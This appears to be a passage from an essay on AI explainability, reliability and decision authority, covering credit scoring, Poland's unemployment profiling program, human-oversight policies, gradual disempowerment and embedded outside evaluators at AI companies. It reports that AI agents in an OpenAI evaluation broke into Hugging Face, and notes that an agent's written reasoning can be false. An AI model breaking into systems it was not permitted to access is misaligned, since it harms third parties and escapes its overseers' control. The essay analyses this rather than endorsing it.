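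The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has made a broader case for a right to explanation. She bases it on informed self-advocacy, her term for people's ability to represent their interests to the institutions that have power over them. People need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and how an institution applied them so that they can object to mistakes. An applicant who hears only that a lender is right about 95% of people can't plan or object, because she doesn't know the rules or whether the lender was wrong about her.

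Her interest in reasons is partly an interest in accurate decisions. Suppose a black box wrongly refuses 5 of every 100 good borrowers and a points table wrongly refuses 8. If 3 of those 8 use the reasons they receive to get the refusal reversed, the two systems end up with the same number of mistakes. The right to reasons would then not reduce accuracy, and everyone would also know the rules. If hardly anyone gets a refusal reversed, the lender has to weigh the extra mistakes against whatever the reasons are worth in themselves. Vredenburgh shows that they are worth something, but not how many extra mistakes they would justify.

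### Decisions that suit each side

The case for trusting a reliable black box is strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer and can soon find out whether the program gave it. Finding fractures on X-rays is a good example, because further scans and the patient's recovery can reveal many mistakes. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, finds that the strongest studies of fracture detection support using AI to sort urgent cases or provide a second reading. The case is also stronger if patients can decline the program, and if the people harmed by its errors are the ones who benefit from its accuracy.

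A success rate applies only to the task researchers tested. In 2016, Hinton said there was no need to train new radiologists. The Decoder reports that he now says he was too hasty and focused too narrowly on image analysis. Programs have made radiologists faster and more accurate but have not replaced them.

The case for explanations is stronger for loans, criminal sentences and welfare investigations. A bank finds out whether the people it accepted repay, but never whether those it refused would have, so its success rate omits most of the mistakes that refused applicants care about. No later measurement can show that a six-year sentence was fairer than a four-year one. The person affected usually cannot opt out, and knowing the reasons may help her correct a false fact or change what she does next. Simple models often perform about as well as black boxes on the records used for these decisions,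 so requiring reasons may reduce accuracy only slightly.

Cancer treatment falls between the two. A patient may gladly accept an unexplained recommendation that has done well in recent trials at hospitals like hers. She has more reason to want an explanation if the results are ten years old, or if the choice depends on how she values a longer life against a more comfortable one.

Deciding when to rely on AI agents is harder because they may never do quite the same job twice. An agent's record on last year's software projects is weak evidence of how it will do on a different project this year, and a mistake may not show until the work is finished. The agent's written reasoning can be incomplete or false, but on an unfamiliar job it may still give the earliest sign that something has gone wrong.

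## How would explainability change who decides?

Someone has to let a program's decisions stand, however good its record is. Decision authority is the power to let a decision stand or to overrule it, whoever prepared it. When a bank uses a program to refuse a loan, several parties share this authority. The developer chooses the records the program learns from and the outcome it predicts. The bank sets the score needed for approval and decides which cases a person reviews. The loan officer may be able to overrule the program. The applicant can correct her details or challenge the refusal, and a regulator or auditor can investigate the bank. The program has no legal authority, but its output becomes the decision if nobody ever changes it.

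In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They argued that real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who knows much less than her subordinate will usually approve what he proposes. A loan officer reviewing a program she cannot follow is in a similar position.

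### What people can do with a reason

An applicant who learns only that her score was too low can ask the bank to look again, but she has nothing definite to dispute. If she learns that the program counted missed payments, she may be able to show that they belonged to someone else with the same name, and the bank then has to answer a specific claim.

A loan officer needs to know a program's reasons so that she can defend overruling it. If she follows the program and the loan goes badly, few people will blame her, but if she overrules it and the same happens, her manager will ask why. If she knows that the program refused an applicant because of payments missed while in hospital, she can write this down and defend her decision. Otherwise she can say only that she disagreed with a program whose record may be better than hers, so her safest choice is to let the refusal stand.

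When an AI program explains its decisions to a bank officer, her manager can use the same explanations to control her. The bank might require officers to answer each of the program's reasons before they overrule it, which could make decisions more consistent but would also make overruling more work.

People also gain power by controlling the means of explanation. An applicant cannot rerun the program with different facts or examine its weights. The bank, or the supplier if the program runs on the supplier's computers, can therefore decide who gets an explanation and which one. If interpretability research succeeds but access stays as it is, developers will gain the most, because they will be able to check other people's explanations without having to let anyone check their own.

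### Does the person in the loop decide?

Many governments try to keep authority with people by requiring a human to review or approve what a system proposes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies and found little evidence to support them. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases.

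Green's second criticism is that these policies can do harm. Officials feel safer adopting a faulty program if a person is supposed to correct it, and when the program fails, they and the company that sold it can blame that person. He proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a program. This seems right, although much of the evidence comes from experiments, where reviewers have less at stake than they would at work. Poor reviewers may also be better than none.

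From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer. The program scored each entry from 0 to 8 and used the scores to choose the profile, according to GISWatch, a digital rights publication. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. The program put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

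The rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. A clerk probably had more influence during the interview, when she chose the preset answer that best matched what the person told her, than after the program gave its result. The scoring was secret, so she could not know how her choice would affect the result.

Clerks had good reason to want more say. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied the psychological model behind the scores. The designers had also adjusted the formula to fit their prior assumptions rather than the results of their analyses. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Single mothers, people with disabilities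 and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

The program had also taken authority from parliament. Polish law had previously defined the groups who could receive services. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that the government replaced these legal categories with selection rules that unknown experts had written into an algorithm, and presented this as a technical improvement. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the case to the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the program could use. The government eventually scrapped the program.

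The Polish program was a black box because the government kept its formula secret. A set of scores from 0 to 8 can be as easy to follow as a points table. If the government had published the formula, clerks and claimants could have found some of its faults. But a clerk who understood exactly why a profile was wrong would still have faced rules that made it hard to change. To give clerks real authority, the government would have had to publish the formula and let them depart from it.

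We cannot judge reviewers by how rarely they overrule a program unless we know how often it is wrong. Suppose clerks change 10 of 1,000 results. If those were the program's only mistakes, the clerks caught them all, but if it made 200, they left at least 190 uncorrected. An agency could measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by adding test cases with known errors, much as airport scanners sometimes show screeners a fake image of a weapon.

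Even expert investigators may rely on AI to check AI. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had too many records to read. They acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers drew the conclusions, but AI agents had selected much of the evidence they saw. This is a single investigation of how people read records, and it doesn't show how often they overrule decisions.

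### Rule by algorithm

In 2016, the philosopher Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, considered what happens when public bodies rely on algorithms for more and more of their decisions. He set aside privacy and asked whether such decisions would still be legitimate, which means roughly that people have good reason to accept them as binding. His argument can be simplified as follows:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can take part in the process and understand it.
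2. Algorithms increasingly make the process too complex or too well hidden for this.
3. Greater reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions get better.

Danaher considers two responses. People could keep algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose whatever the algorithms do better. Or they could accept the algorithms and find ways to keep up with them, perhaps by enhancing human abilities. He thinks neither is likely to succeed, at least without sacrificing other things we value.

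Explainability would help with only part of this problem, because a woman can understand exactly why the state cut her benefits without having had any say in the rule.

Legitimacy also probably does not require everyone to understand the process. Few citizens could follow the economic models their finance ministry uses, but most would not call the budget illegitimate, since an elected parliament has approved it. The Polish commissioner's main objection likewise concerned who had authorised the program's use of data, not whether claimants could follow the calculation.

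Danaher's argument is still persuasive where parliament cannot find out what it is approving. If no judge, auditor or parliamentary adviser can explain a program, members who vote to adopt it are agreeing to accept whatever it produces. It seems reasonable to make the more modest demand that some people who answer to the public be able to understand the program, and that everyone else be able to get help from them.

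### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this worry beyond government. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system were hostile and no single advance transformed the world, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe.

Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, the people who run these institutions have less reason to consider everyone else. One loss of influence can also lead to another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may be slower to regulate them, which would let those companies replace more workers.

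Understanding AI would help people notice that it was making more of their decisions, but it would not remove the incentives to let it. A company's board might understand why an AI system's plan was better than its own, and adopt it for that reason. If this happened often enough, the board would forget how to make plans itself, even though it still approved every one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one. It points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This is open to question, because people who are losing influence can still vote, strike or stop buying. In Slow Burn, one of the British scenarios for 2030, the Government Office for Science imagines public opposition discouraging some uses of AI in healthcare, education and criminal justice.

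Another objection is that people who hand over a task do not lose power if they can take it back. But a company that hires an outside accountant can bring the work back in-house only while qualified accountants are available. In the Augmented Growth scenario, people still review most of AI's work and would keep the right to take over, but many workers could not do so because their skills are declining and they struggle when the systems fail.

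Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives, and they call for more data. They think people can prevent this outcome through regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen human influence. Their argument is a good reason to watch who makes decisions in practice, but we cannot use it to predict whether or how quickly influence will shift.

### When better explanations lead to more delegation

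Opacity sometimes protects human authority, because an organisation may keep people in charge of decisions that it could not otherwise defend. A bank considering whether to remove its loan officers' review might compare

s with q × r × L

where s is the saving per application, q is the chance that the applicant brings a legal challenge, r is the chance that the bank loses, and L is the cost of losing. Removing the review pays if s is larger.

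Suppose the bank would save €20 per application by replacing its officers with a program, one applicant in 1,000 sues, and each defeat costs €30,000. If the bank cannot explain the program's decisions and always loses, lawsuits cost it an expected €30 per application, so it keeps the officers. If good explanations let it win two-thirds of the cases, the expected cost falls to €10, so it replaces them.

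The figures are invented, but the incentive is realistic. Applicants who challenge a refusal would get better reasons than before, but those who don't would lose the only person who might have noticed a mistake in their case. Whether applicants are better off overall depends on how many mistakes the officers were catching, and Green's review suggests they may have caught few. If so, delegation would do applicants little harm, and the bank could spend some of the savings on testing the program.

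AI companies may benefit similarly from outside checks. They present external evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. An evaluator's approval could make it easier for a company to give its systems more autonomy.

### Who gets to look inside

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that he promised them desks, badges, company computers and the right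 to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

Both companies then tried to limit what evaluators could publish, according to the Reuters article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict editorial control because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. The information a company most wants to protect can be the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

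Anthropic reached an agreement with METR within days. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares four of the arrangements, using terms reported by Reuters, Mother Jones and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company and evaluator | Access | Publication |
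|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
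| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models and records, and staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

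OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and finds the evaluators credible, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, doubts the assessments are independent at all. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will see some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data.

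The evaluators gain the power to object in public. None of the reported terms let them stop a training run or a release, so the companies still decide what to do about a finding. The companies also choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. METR and Redwood said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack, though they stood by their conclusions and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

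Money can create a similar dependence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models, although Anthropic says the funding should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. More than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

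A law could shift more authority than these voluntary agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as one of the principles for AI legislation. Companies could then no longer withdraw access when they disliked a report, though the evaluators' authority would still depend largely on who chose them and how much they could see. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes a framework from AVERI, an AI auditing institute, that defines four levels of assurance and makes credible audits depend on deep access.

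Even complete access would not guarantee good answers. A researcher at Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the settings tested. These evaluators are also looking for dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards, so they will not be able to tell a refused applicant why a bank's language model turned her down.

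### Four possible worlds

A system can be explainable or reliable without being both. Here, a system is explainable if the affected person, the professional and the auditor can each get a faithful explanation in time to use it, and reliable if it makes fewer mistakes than people would. The table shows who would probably have real authority over three kinds of decision. Its entries are inferences, though real cases and experiments support some of them.

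| | Credit refusal | Hospital diagnosis | A company's AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable and reliable | The bank, under rules that others can examine | The doctor and patient | Managers, who delegate most of the work |
| Explainable but unreliable | The loan officer, if the bank lets her overrule | The doctor, if she notices the fault | Managers, who approve important steps |
| Opaque but reliable | The bank and its supplier | The hospital, which decides when doctors may depart from the program | The agents, within goals that managers set |
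| Opaque and unreliable | Whoever wrote the rules | Whoever chose the program, until its failures become visible | The agents, until someone stops them |

**Credit.** If the lending program is explainable and reliable, the applicant can correct false information and plan her next application, and the loan officer has little left to do. People can still dispute the rule itself, including whether the applicant's district should count, and regulators or courts can make the bank change it. If the program is explainable but unreliable, the applicant or the officer can identify a particular fault for the developer to fix. Everyone then gains from the explanation, provided the bank lets someone act on it.

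If a program is opaque but reliable, an applicant can check only the facts it was given. She can ask for a human review, but the reviewer has no grounds for a different answer unless the applicant supplies something new. A regulator can count refusals and can order changes.

Poland's profiling program was opaque and unreliable, yet it lasted about five years, even though claimants complained about individual results and many job centres wanted changes. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the program's legal basis, so no one had to show how it had treated a particular person. A bank with an equally poor program might abandon it sooner because bad loans would cost it money, but wrongful refusals of good borrowers would be much less visible.

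**Diagnosis.** A doctor who receives a reliable diagnosis with good reasons can check them against the scan and discuss the options with her patient, who can object to an assumption behind the recommendation. If the program is unreliable, the doctor can use its explanation to overrule it. But in the *JAMA* experiment, clinicians using a biased model did no better when an explanation showed its fault. It would be safer to leave corrections to people who study the program before the hospital uses it, as Caruana and colleagues did with the asthma rule.

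If the program is reliable but opaque, doctors who overrule it on instinct will make things worse on average. A hospital that knows this may discourage them from doing so, which leaves the doctor mainly to communicate the result. The patient can still decline the treatment or ask for another opinion. Only the developer can repair the program, though the hospital can stop using it. If the program is both opaque and unreliable, doctors and patients can't see any reasoning to dispute, and the hospital may learn of the problem only from its results. It will then need doctors who can still make the diagnosis themselves.

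A company's managers would probably delegate most readily to AI agents that were both reliable and explainable. They could ask why an agent had signed a contract, and cancel similar contracts if they disliked the answer. If the agents were explainable but unreliable, managers would have reason to approve each payment or contract in advance, and could use the explanations to change the agents' instructions. Approving everything in advance would keep people in charge, but might take so long that the agents saved little work.

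If the agents are reliable but opaque, managers can judge them only by results. They can change the goals or shut the agents down, but on an unfamiliar project they have no basis for preferring their own plan to the agents' plan. A customer or supplier harmed by an agent can complain to the company, but its staff may not know why the agent acted as it did either.

The Hugging Face attack comes closest to the case of agents that are opaque and unreliable, although investigators could later explain a good deal from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hugging Face had never agreed to OpenAI's evaluation and could not object until the agents had broken in. OpenAI controlled the records that outsiders needed. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps.

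The British scenarios suggest that progress on both explainability and reliability would not settle who decides. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are similar in both respects, but people stay in the loop for most tasks only in Augmented Growth, because of social expectations, laws and a shortage of computing power. In Transformation Economy, managers keep final approval of high-level strategic decisions but "override AI less and less", as the Government Office for Science puts it. Their formal authority stays the same, so someone looking only at their company's rules would not notice the change.
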